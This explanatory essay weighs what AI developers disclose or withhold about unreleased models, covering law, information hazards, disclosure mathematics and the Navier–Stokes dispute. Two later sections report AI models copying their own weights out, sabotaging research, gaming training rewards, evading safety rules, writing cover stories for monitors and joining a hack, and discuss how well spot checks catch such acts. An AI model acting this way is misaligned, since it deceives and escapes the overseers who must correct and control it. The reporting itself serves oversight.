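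A company selling shares for the first time also faces limits on publicity, which are meant to make investors rely on the official document rather than on excitement. Before filing publicly, the company may announce little more than its plan to offer shares. Anthropic (2026) published a short notice of this kind on 1 June, as Rule 135 permits. Between filing and sale, the company may make written offers only in approved forms. In 2004 *Playboy* published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's offering, and Google had to add the text to its registration statement.

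The limits do not stop a developer from launching products or publishing research. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 nine days before pricing its shares. A separate SEC rule protects the kind of factual information that a company regularly gives its customers. A researcher's boast about an unreleased model is riskier, because investors could read it as a reason to buy shares. The company's lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage hints from staff just when outsiders most want information.

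Once a company has listed, it must also obey Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. If executives give material information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must also make it public, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential.

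Regulation FD leaves developers free to brief governments and most outside experts. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi announced on 30 November that he had seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result. The regulation does not cover showing a paper to a cryptographer for technical review. However, anyone who used a confidential draft to trade Anthropic's shares could face an insider-trading case.

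### Misleading customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers, so it can act whether or not a developer has listed its shares. Federal law lets it pursue "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

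Silence can sometimes be unlawful too. In 1984 the FTC found that International Harvester had not deceived farmers by failing to warn them properly that hot fuel could spray from its tractors, because the omission implied nothing false. But the FTC found the omission unfair, because it had caused serious injuries that buyers could not reasonably have avoided. The same reasoning would easily apply to a hidden danger in an AI product. It is harder to apply to a model that customers cannot use, unless the model harms them in some other way, such as by breaking into their systems during a test.

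In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC may never bring a case. Unlike customers, though, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

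### False statements about catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to collect.

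The law covers unreleased models, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

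This definition is narrower than it seems. A developer might falsely deny that its model had found a way to break a bank's encryption. If the danger were that human thieves would use the method, the denial might fall outside SB 53, however large the possible losses. The ban would be much more likely to apply if the developer falsely denied that the model could carry out the whole attack on its own.

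The law exempts a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold, so an executive who sincerely believes a model is safe gets no protection if the company's own test results made that belief unreasonable. Cases will be harder when experts inside the company disagreed. No court appears to have ruled on how much of that disagreement a developer may leave out. A developer might argue that the US Constitution protects its scientific opinions.

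### What developers may still keep to themselves

None of these laws creates a general duty to tell the public that an unreleased model exists, what it can do or what researchers have found with it. SB 53 separately requires reports, some of which go only to the state. A listed company must update investors on its main risks in regular reports, but it can often do so without describing a particular model or finding.

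Nasdaq's listing rules are stricter than federal law. Companies on the exchange should promptly disclose material information, though they may delay when disclosure would harm a legitimate business aim, and the exchange can press them to address rumours that move their shares. Investors generally can't sue over a breach of these rules, but they can sue over a misleading answer. In *Greenfield v. Heublein, Inc*, a company in merger talks told the New York Stock Exchange that it knew of no reason for unusual trading in its shares. Most of the judges excused the answer. A dissenting judge wrote that the company could have stayed silent or said "no comment", but once it answered, it had a duty not to mislead. The Supreme Court later decided *Basic*, which rejected the majority's test that merger talks were not material until the parties had agreed in principle.

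A cautious lawyer will therefore often advise a developer to say nothing. Silence is usually safe, but a company that confirms only part of a finding may mislead people by leaving out the rest. It can reduce that risk by saying openly what it is withholding, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 5 December, though it would still be liable for any false reassurance in what it disclosed.

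## What harm can come from revealing that a capability exists?

Developers usually explain their silence by saying that the information could help somebody do damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named such dangers information hazards, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts them partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of his types apply to announcements about unreleased models.

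A data hazard comes from specific, detailed material, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. For an AI developer, that material could be working code for an attack that a model has devised, or the file of numbers that makes up the model. Someone who gets hold of either can use it without understanding how it works.

An idea hazard is a risk created by sharing a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a capable team needs. A developer would create a similar risk if it explained, even without identifying the flaws, that its model breaks into networks by combining minor flaws that look harmless separately.

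Attention hazards arise even when the information is already public. An attacker has to work out which of the countless ways to cause harm are worth pursuing. If a developer publishes a ranked list of the dangerous tasks at which its model most exceeds human experts, it gives attackers a shortlist, even if every technique on it is already in a textbook. Bostrom points out that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest weaknesses, the more an adversary can learn from their discussions.

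A signalling hazard comes from what a statement or action reveals about whoever is behind it. A developer that says it is withholding a dangerous result also reveals that it has a model capable of finding one, which gives thieves a reason to break in. A company can also send a signal without saying anything, for instance by suddenly replacing an encryption method throughout its systems.

Confirming a finding without giving details removes the data hazard and most of the idea hazard, but leaves the other two hazards. Complete silence is safer only if nobody notices it. Bostrom warns that clumsy secrecy often backfires, because an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

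### What a bare announcement tells people

Showing that something is possible can help others repeat it, because they then know that looking for a way to do it is worth the cost. Suppose a criminal group would have to spend $10 million on computing to look for a practical weakness in a cipher, and could make $100 million from one. It thinks there is a 5% chance that such a weakness exists, and a 40% chance of finding it if it does. On average the search would bring in $2 million (5% × 40% × $100 million), so the group doesn't search. If a credible company announces that the weakness exists, the 5% becomes 100% and the average return rises to $40 million, so the group now has a good reason to search, even though it has learned nothing about how the attack works.

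People who are already searching also benefit. They can drop other targets, persist through failures that would otherwise discourage them, and stop trying to prove that no attack exists.

Attackers now react very quickly to hints about flaws in ordinary software. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, found in August 2026 that attempts to exploit flaws began within minutes of developers sharing fixes for discussion. In one case, which Willison (2026) quotes, probes reached a website in about ten minutes, while preparing a fix normally takes a few days. But a proposed fix gives attackers much more to work with than a bare announcement would, because anyone can compare it with the old code and see what was wrong.

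### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

A rumour with almost no technical content had a large effect on mathematics a few days later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow under these equations can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using Claude and OpenAI's models. Their breakthrough, which Willison dates to 15 August, was a proof that singularities can form in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (the fluid's internal friction), when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They then began turning the barely readable computer-generated proof into a proper paper,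 and did not announce the result.

Word got out anyway, in garbled form. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. OpenAI had been training a new internal model for four days, and it set the model to work on every Millennium problem still open and a few other problems. Separate groups of agents tried to prove and to disprove that flows always stay smooth. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a singularity in the Euler equations without any outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of around 10,000 agents proved that a singularity can form in the Navier–Stokes equations when a smooth force acts on the fluid. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars",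 according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The rumour was wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a problem about the Euler equations, not Navier–Stokes. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. Yet the rumour was enough to make a rival think that problems of this difficulty were within reach of current models. It may have brought the proof forward by only days or weeks. OpenAI says the new model's jump in performance also inspired the effort, so the company would probably have tried famous problems soon anyway.

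Buckmaster and Alpöge published their work on 7 September, and OpenAI published its proof the next day. Buckmaster released an account of his conversations with OpenAI alongside the papers, and the two sides still disagree about several parts of it.

The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, throughout the project, so the most serious question is whether OpenAI benefited from their unpublished work. Buckmaster says he asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions and got no answer. He accuses nobody, and says he does not know whether OpenAI used the data. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this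 unlikely.

Buckmaster was also suspicious of the route OpenAI's model took. Mathematicians could settle the official problem by proving any one of four statements, two of which allow an outside force, and he knew of almost nobody else working on those two. OpenAI says it gave its agents all four statements and that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that strategy in the literature without seeing anyone's drafts, which would explain the overlap.

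The argument about credit is harder to resolve because it concerns private calls. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies ever asking for this on Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that he thought an Anthropic employee should not be an author of it. Buckmaster took a remark about ruining his career as a threat, and Bubeck has apologised for the wording.

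They also disagree about how much people helped the model. Bubeck had told Alpöge that it needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says its staff chose the problems, moved agents between them and used Codex to pass the best ideas from group to group. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. Both accounts could be true, since managing a search is different from supplying the ideas. No independent body has examined the dispute, and TNW suggests that checking the pair's data settings and the agents' logs would settle some of it.

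The leak led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish sooner than they wanted, and Buckmaster apologised for the quality of the writing. The mathematician Terence Tao warned more broadly that if a rumour can set off a massive AI effort to finish somebody else's problem, researchers have a reason to stop sharing promising directions with anyone (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Weighing the warning against the hint

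Defenders also need to know that a weakness exists, because they are unlikely to rush to replace a method they believe is sound. An announcement therefore speeds up both attackers and defenders. A simple model with made-up numbers shows how to compare the effects.

Suppose attackers who do not have a secret weakness find it for themselves at a steady rate of $\lambda$ per month, and defenders need $T$ months to replace the vulnerable method. If $\lambda$ is 0.02, attackers have about a 2% chance of success in any month. The chance that they have still found nothing after $T$ months is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the chance that they find it before the defenders finish is

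$$P(\text{harm}) = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

Suppose that if the developer keeps the weakness secret, $\lambda$ is 0.02 and defenders follow their old timetable, so $T$ is 48 months. Then $\lambda T$ is 0.96 and the chance of harm is about 62%. Suppose that if the developer announces that the weakness exists, $\lambda$ doubles to 0.04 but $T$ falls to 18 months. Then $\lambda T$ is 0.72 and the chance of harm is about 51%.

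Since the chance of harm depends only on the product $\lambda T$, announcing helps whenever it makes that product smaller:

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{announced}}}{\lambda_{\text{secret}}} < \frac{T_{\text{secret}}}{T_{\text{announced}}}.$$

The announcement does more good than harm if it speeds up rediscovery by a smaller factor than it cuts the defenders' time. Here it cuts that time by a factor of 48/18, so attackers would have to become more than about 2.7 times as fast at rediscovery for the harm to outweigh the good.

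| Effect of the announcement on attackers' monthly rate | Chance of harm if defenders finish in 18 months |
|---|---|
| No change | 30% |
| Doubles | 51% |
| Rises 2.7 times | 62%, the same as with secrecy |
| Rises 5 times | 83% |
| Rises 10 times | 97% |

A developer can apply the same test to each extra detail. Suppose naming the weak algorithm would cut the defenders' time from 18 months to 15, because they would know which systems to replace first. Naming it would be worthwhile only if it raised the attackers' rate by less than a fifth. The increase could easily be larger, since attackers would no longer have to divide their effort among several algorithms. But if defenders can't start work without the name, a warning that omits it might be useless.

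The model omits a lot, including any rise in the attackers' rate as AI models improve. If the rate doubled every year from the same starting points, the chance of harm would be over 99% with secrecy and about 72% with an announcement, because the secret has to last four years and attackers would have much stronger models by the end. A sudden burst of effort after an announcement would instead favour secrecy. OpenAI went from a rumour to a proof in under a week, and if attackers could do the same with a cipher, most of the danger would come before defenders had replaced anything.

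Harm is also a matter of degree. Defenders can protect the most valuable systems first, which makes a late attack less damaging than an early one. Whoever rediscovers the weakness may be a friendly researcher who reports it. An attacker may also have found it years ago, in which case secrecy protects nobody and a warning can only help. The calculation also omits the expense of a rushed replacement and the mistakes made during it.

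### How often people find the same flaw

The best measurements of rediscovery come from software. The Heartbleed flaw, which exposed the memory of many web servers, had gone unnoticed for about two years when researchers at Google and at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it within days of each other in 2014. Two large studies in 2017 produced quite different estimates of how common such coincidences are.

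Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied more than 200 zero-day flaws, meaning flaws unknown to the software's maker. The collection came from a private group that kept such flaws for its own use. Outsiders found about 5.7% of them in a year, according to *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the slides for a joint talk at the Black Hat conference by researchers from both studies. That is about 0.5% a month, a quarter of the rate in the illustrative model.

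Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Vulnerability Rediscovery*, used a much larger set of reported flaws in browsers, Android and other software. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were found again within a year, or 1.4% to 1.9% a month, which is close to the model's 2%.

At RAND's rate, the chance of rediscovery over four years is 21%, and at the other study's range of rates, it is 48% to 59%. The gap is probably largely because the teams could see different flaws. A private group keeps flaws that others have missed, while many people search popular browsers for flaws to earn rewards. The length of the period studied also affects the estimate, according to the conference slides.

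This disagreement affects the size of the risk more than what a developer should do. Whether an announcement helps depends on how much it changes each side's speed, not on how fast attackers were to begin with. At RAND's rate, the announcement in the illustrative model would lower the chance of harm from 21% to 16%. At the highest rate in the other study, the chance would fall from 59% to 49%.

In a rough check against RAND's data, the assumption that flaws become public at a steady rate fits the long-lived flaws well but slightly understates how many become public early. The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. At a steady rate, a quarter would have lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The actual figures were 1.51 and 9.5 years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

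RAND's findings did not match the experience of Logan Brown, whose company sold zero-day flaws. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that the flaws lasted about a year on average and never more than three. How long flaws last matters to governments too. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observed that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom choose to tell a software maker about a flaw they could use themselves.

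These figures are hard to apply to a mathematical weakness that an AI model finds in 2026, because they describe programming errors from a time when people did most of the searching. If cryptographers studied a method for decades without finding its weakness, rediscovery by people must be very slow. The rate for a rival with a similar model could be hundreds of times higher, but nobody has enough cases to measure that rate.

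### When publication favours defence

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research would help defenders more than attackers. They say this depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, how well each side can understand and use it, how many people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

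Most of these points favour publishing an ordinary software flaw. The maker can write a repair in days and send it to millions of machines, and attackers may already know about the flaw. For these reasons, computer security researchers have come to favour disclosure, usually after giving the maker time to fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting this practice. If someone publishes a better way to generate convincing propaganda, there is no comparable repair for people's tendency to believe it.

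A weakness in widely used encryption falls between these cases because a fix exists but takes years to install. Defenders can switch to the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, so an early warning that omits the method gives them most of the benefit of full disclosure. A developer whose finding had no known fix would have a stronger reason to share details with researchers, who would need them to design one.

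The harm also depends on who has access to capable models. If a developer announces that its model is excellent at hacking and lets only defenders use it, they can search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. If rivals have already released similar models, attackers who see the announcement can try hacking with those models too.

### Commercial secrets

Companies also have ordinary business reasons to avoid disclosure. Bostrom describes a competitiveness hazard, the risk that a rival becomes stronger by learning what you know, and treats the loss of intellectual property as a special case. Under US law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people do not know it and cannot easily find it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The recipe for training a model can qualify, as can a way of preparing data or coordinating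 thousands of agents.

Trade secret law protects owners against theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but not against a rival who discovers the secret independently or by taking a product apart. Publishing the secret ends the protection, but a company can brief a government or an outside expert in confidence without necessarily losing it.

OpenAI gave its competitors quite a lot of help in September. It reported how it grouped the agents and passed ideas between groups, and said that the Navier–Stokes work took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces). A rival could organise its agents the same way and estimate the cost. But OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training method, which a competitor would need to build an equivalent.

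A weakness in common encryption has little legitimate commercial value, since a company can't openly sell a product that exploits it. But the prompts, tools and training techniques used to find it could help a competitor improve its models, as well as help a criminal find the same weakness. A developer that says it is withholding its methods for security may be telling the truth and also protecting its business.

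Outsiders can get some idea of which reason matters more by asking whether the missing fact would help an attacker. The size of a training run would interest a competitor but would rarely help anyone break a cipher. If a company still withholds the details after defenders have finished their repairs, it must have a reason other than security. Its past behaviour is also evidence. In July, Anthropic published the researcher's prompts and some of the model's reasoning for its attacks on HAWK and AES, which suggests that it does not always treat such material as a trade secret. That makes its security reason for withholding methods in December more believable, though the model and the techniques may have been more valuable by then.

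A developer that describes a model as too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that it is ahead of its competitors, which can be good for business. This possible benefit gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show that the danger is invented, since a model that really is dangerous would be impressive too.

### If others will find it anyway

Secrecy about a discovery stops working once somebody else makes it. Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote on 4 December in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders "or a handful of AI laboratories". Slowing legitimate research would therefore leave adversaries free to make the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in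 their joint statement the next day. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. This gives her a commercial interest in more cryptography, but her argument does not depend on it.

She opposes slowing the research, but she calls responsible disclosure "essential" for discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when defenders need time. Her position therefore doesn't support the argument that developers should publish an attack because others will find it anyway.

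The events of 2026 only partly support her premise. OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and OpenAI reportedly reproduced much of Anthropic's elliptic-curve result within about a month. But a rumour prompted the work on Navier–Stokes, and nobody outside the companies knows what hints passed between them in the other cases. Both companies are also among the best-equipped laboratories in the world. The Navier–Stokes proof took millions of dollars and a model that nobody else could use. A well-funded state might match that, but an ordinary criminal group could not yet. Parallel discovery is therefore a strong reason to expect other leading laboratories to catch up soon, but a weaker reason to expect an attack within weeks.

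Fast rediscovery does not by itself make openness the better policy. Suppose attackers in the illustrative model would find the weakness at a rate of 0.2 a month, ten times the earlier figure. Keeping it secret for 48 months would almost certainly fail, but so would announcing it, if the announcement doubled the rate and defenders took 18 months to replace their encryption. After the announcement, they would have to finish in under two months to bring the chance of harm below half. Very few organisations could move that quickly, so the rest would have to protect their most important systems first and accept losses elsewhere.

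Bostrom raises a more fundamental objection in a discussion of military research. A country that is far ahead may make itself less safe by inventing a new weapon, because the knowledge eventually leaks and its enemies get the weapon sooner than they would have on their own. He suggests that secrets may even leak faster as the gap between the leader and its rivals grows. An AI laboratory that looks for ways to break encryption could likewise find a method that someone later steals.

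The comparison is imperfect, because a cipher's weakness exists before anyone finds it, and defenders can't respond to a weakness they don't know about. How much the research helps them depends on the target. The lattice papers appeared while organisations could still change their plans. The withheld findings concern older methods, and gave defenders a reason to hurry but no new remedy. Goldwasser's case for continuing the research is stronger for the lattice work. For the older methods, it depends on whether the warning makes organisations move faster and on how well the two companies protect their findings.

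## What do safety and public trust lose when developers withhold?

Keeping quiet about a dangerous capability can protect people from attackers, but it also leaves them unable to prepare for other dangers or judge whether the developer has those dangers under control. If a developer stays quiet too often, few people may believe it when it has something urgent to say.

### Dangerous before release

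Many developers' safety policies focus on testing a model shortly before its release, as carmakers crash-test a car before selling it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that the comparison with cars is poor because a powerful model can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Society expects researchers who study dangerous pathogens to have strong security long before anyone uses their work, and METR thinks it should expect the same of AI developers.

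One danger is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can run it without the developer's safeguards. A company can withdraw a product or tell staff to stop using a model, but as METR points out, the weights remain worth stealing as long as they exist. Security therefore has to be ready before training finishes, not just before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training for this reason.

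Employees can misuse a model too. Developers usually train their products to refuse harmful requests, but staff may have access to a "helpful-only" version that does whatever they ask. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce a photorealistic picture of any scene. An insider who circulates fakes will fool more people if the public doesn't know that such a system exists and so has less reason to suspect a shocking photograph.

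A model may also cause harm that nobody asked for. METR's examples include sabotaging AI research, copying its own weights out of the company, and persuading or coercing people into helping it. Some of this could begin during training, before the developer has run its usual pre-release tests. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible for the hack of Hugging Face, an outside organisation. OpenAI had publicly cleared Astra of involvement, but no other model.

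Staff can limit such behaviour by watching what their models do, but there is too much to watch. By August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Instead of reading it all, staff have started building tools to monitor the agents.

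Suppose reviewers check a random tenth of what an agent does and always recognise misconduct when they see it. If the agent misbehaves on 20 separate occasions, the chance that they catch it at least once is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If it misbehaves only once, by introducing a flaw into the training of the next model, the chance is 10%. Spot checks are therefore much more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single serious act, and they become less effective if the model can disguise what it is doing.

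If the company told the public about these risks, the risks would remain, but outside specialists could look for gaps in its defences, and organisations that a model might attack could prepare. Executives would also find it harder to ignore warnings from their own staff.

METR concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives some protection, and it compares disclosure to reporting a software flaw, which a responsible person does not announce the moment they find it. It doesn't ask developers to reveal everything, but it wants them to publish how they decide to train a more powerful model, when they will disclose a dangerous capability and how they limit the risks of using it internally. A company could publish these rules without helping a thief very much.

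### Progress that outsiders can't see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by the safety lab Apollo Research, considers what happens when a company uses its best model to do much of its AI research. The model helps build a better one, which does the next round of research faster, and so on. In the report's worked example, a company makes a year's progress in six months. These models may have access to the company's code, computers and training runs that no customer would get. If one has aims its developers did not intend, it could pass them on to its successors.

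Faster research also makes the public's information go out of date sooner, even if a company becomes no more secretive. Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview fifteen weeks before the public got a model of the same class. At the usual pace of research, that put the public fifteen weeks of progress behind. If research went twice as fast, the same wait would put the public behind by as much progress as now takes thirty weeks, and at four times the speed, by as much as now takes more than a year.

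A model that speeds up one part of research may speed up the whole much less. Suppose AI does half the work ten times as fast, but the other half, such as waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. The project then takes 55% of its original time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which suggests this sort of limit was real in 2026. The limit could weaken if companies let models check each other's work.

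Outsiders have little evidence for judging how close any company is to runaway progress. Anthropic assessed the risk in a February 2026 report, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Doubts among the staff

Some people with access to the unreleased models are alarmed. Mills's sources said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources said these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, but others doubted it and said the companies should stop training new models.

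The sources gave two main reasons. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and is rewarded for passing tests. A more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety rules. The other is that researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, and the most advanced models show less of that reasoning. Some have reportedly written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

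The sources are anonymous and may not be typical. Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and "many" could mean almost any number. But some staff have said similar things under their own names. In September, the head of Anthropic's alignment research wrote that the speed of development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Employees told her they feared that executives would put profits first. The public can't tell who is right, because it hasn't seen the models or the tests.

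If a company stops releasing its best models but keeps using them, it prevents misuse by customers but not theft, misuse by staff or loss of control over a model. So if the employees who would stop training are right that control is failing, their position is more consistent than that of employees who would only stop releases. But a company that stopped training could no longer study the problem in the models that have it, and its rivals might keep training.

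### Power for those who know

People who learn early what AI can do can act on it before everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI know which encryption methods their researchers weakened, so they can decide which of their own systems to upgrade first, while a hospital has to guess. Companies can also lobby for laws that suit their unreleased models while legislators are still thinking about the ones on sale.

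METR argues that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI, and that people have a right to know what is happening so that they can prepare or object. *AI Behind Closed Doors* goes further and warns that a small group could accumulate power without anyone noticing. In the past, anyone trying to do that needed many people to cooperate, and some of them would refuse or tell others. A group with enough capable AI agents would need fewer people.

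If companies reserve their best models for internal use, they could still sell products built with them for science, mathematics and other fields. Mills says some people favour this arrangement. The companies would then decide who gets which benefits, and customers could judge the models only by their output.

A good reply to part of this argument is that the same executives would still control a company's best model even if the company announced everything it could do. Publishing the weights or methods would spread the power, but criminals and hostile states would get it too. The public would gain less from a description of the model's abilities, but people can't regulate, vote on or bargain over something they have never heard of. A developer can give that description without giving away the model.

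### Open and vague messages about vaccines

Some of the best experiments on whether openness makes people trust an institution more are about vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (2021), Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues tested different messages on more than 13,000 people in representative samples from the United States and Denmark. Some participants read vague information about a vaccine, while others read open information about its good or bad features. The researchers registered their plans in advance, so they could not choose their analysis after seeing the results.

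People who read an open account of a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it, but they trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated. It also lowered their trust in the authorities and made them more inclined to believe conspiracy theories.

People often conflate the arguments for openness. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, which reports two online experiments, notes that supporters give different reasons: some expect openness to change people's beliefs about vaccines, others want to protect trust in science, and others think it is simply an ethical duty. Petersen's results support the argument about trust, but they also suggest that an institution with bad news should not expect honesty to win people over immediately.

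*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers similar but weaker evidence from a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% of them (265 people) said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 61% felt that key information was missing, and about 91% blamed communication that they couldn't understand. People can be wrong about why they hold an opinion, and the survey can't show what better messages would have done. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a developer can earn trust just by publishing a very long technical document.

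The comparison with vaccines is limited because a health authority can list a vaccine's side effects without helping anyone cause them, whereas a developer that describes an attack on encryption may help someone carry it out. Petersen's findings therefore apply best to facts that would be safe to share, such as how a company's safety tests went or which version of a model it tested. The experiments also compared openness with vagueness but did not test an open refusal to give details, which is roughly what Anthropic and OpenAI offered on 5 December. Such a refusal could plausibly reduce trust less than a vague reassurance would.

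The drop in acceptance may not carry over to AI either. People who hear about side effects have a reason to avoid the vaccine, whereas a company that learns of a weakness in its encryption has a reason to apply the recommended fix. Being open about such a weakness might increase both trust and action. A developer's disclosure that its own product sometimes behaves dangerously is closer to the vaccine case, because customers may respond by not buying the product.

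### Misleading people with the truth

A developer can also lose trust by making true statements that mislead. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied "paltering", the active use of true statements to give someone a false impression, which includes deliberate half-truths. They ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation, with more than 1,750 participants. According to Time, more than half of the business executives in one of the studies admitted to paltering.

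Negotiators who paltered, meaning they misled with true statements, tended to get a better deal than those who were candid, but they were also more likely to reach no deal and to damage their reputations. They thought mainly about their words being true, while the people they had misled thought about the false impression. Listeners judged paltering more harshly when it came in response to a direct question.

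Developers probably underestimate how much a careful half-truth annoys people. A press officer who answers a question about an unreleased model with a true statement about released products may feel honest. If the truth comes out, the reporter will remember asking a direct question and coming away with the wrong answer. The press officer could have said "We won't discuss unreleased models," which would have revealed no more and misled nobody.

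These results may not fully apply to the public's trust in AI developers. Participants in a negotiation have a personal stake in it, and researchers can tell them afterwards how the other side misled them. Most people who follow AI news are closer to onlookers. Rogers has said that outside observers often judge a palterer less harshly than an outright liar, so the public might forgive a developer sooner than a bank that had relied on its words would. People may also never discover that a developer misled them, in which case it loses no trust.

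A separate concern is that a Harvard investigation concluded that Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, had committed research misconduct in other studies. She denies this. In the Many Co-Authors project, her colleagues set out where the data in their joint papers came from. The project's page on this paper, *Living #49*, is not an accusation, but the findings would be more secure if independent teams had repeated them.

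### How much people trust AI companies

Few Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, according to a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over. Anthropic (2026), itself an AI company, paid for the survey, which ran in November and December 2025. Only 15% of respondents said they trusted AI companies to make these decisions, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20%, state and local government got 19%, and independent experts got 43%. The margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points.

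Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this result, which makes it more believable. But the question was about who should make decisions, and a person might trust a company to tell the truth without wanting it to decide the future of AI. The interviews also took place before almost all of the 2026 disclosures, so they can serve as a baseline for later surveys but can't show whether the handling of Mythos, Astra or the encryption findings changed anyone's mind.

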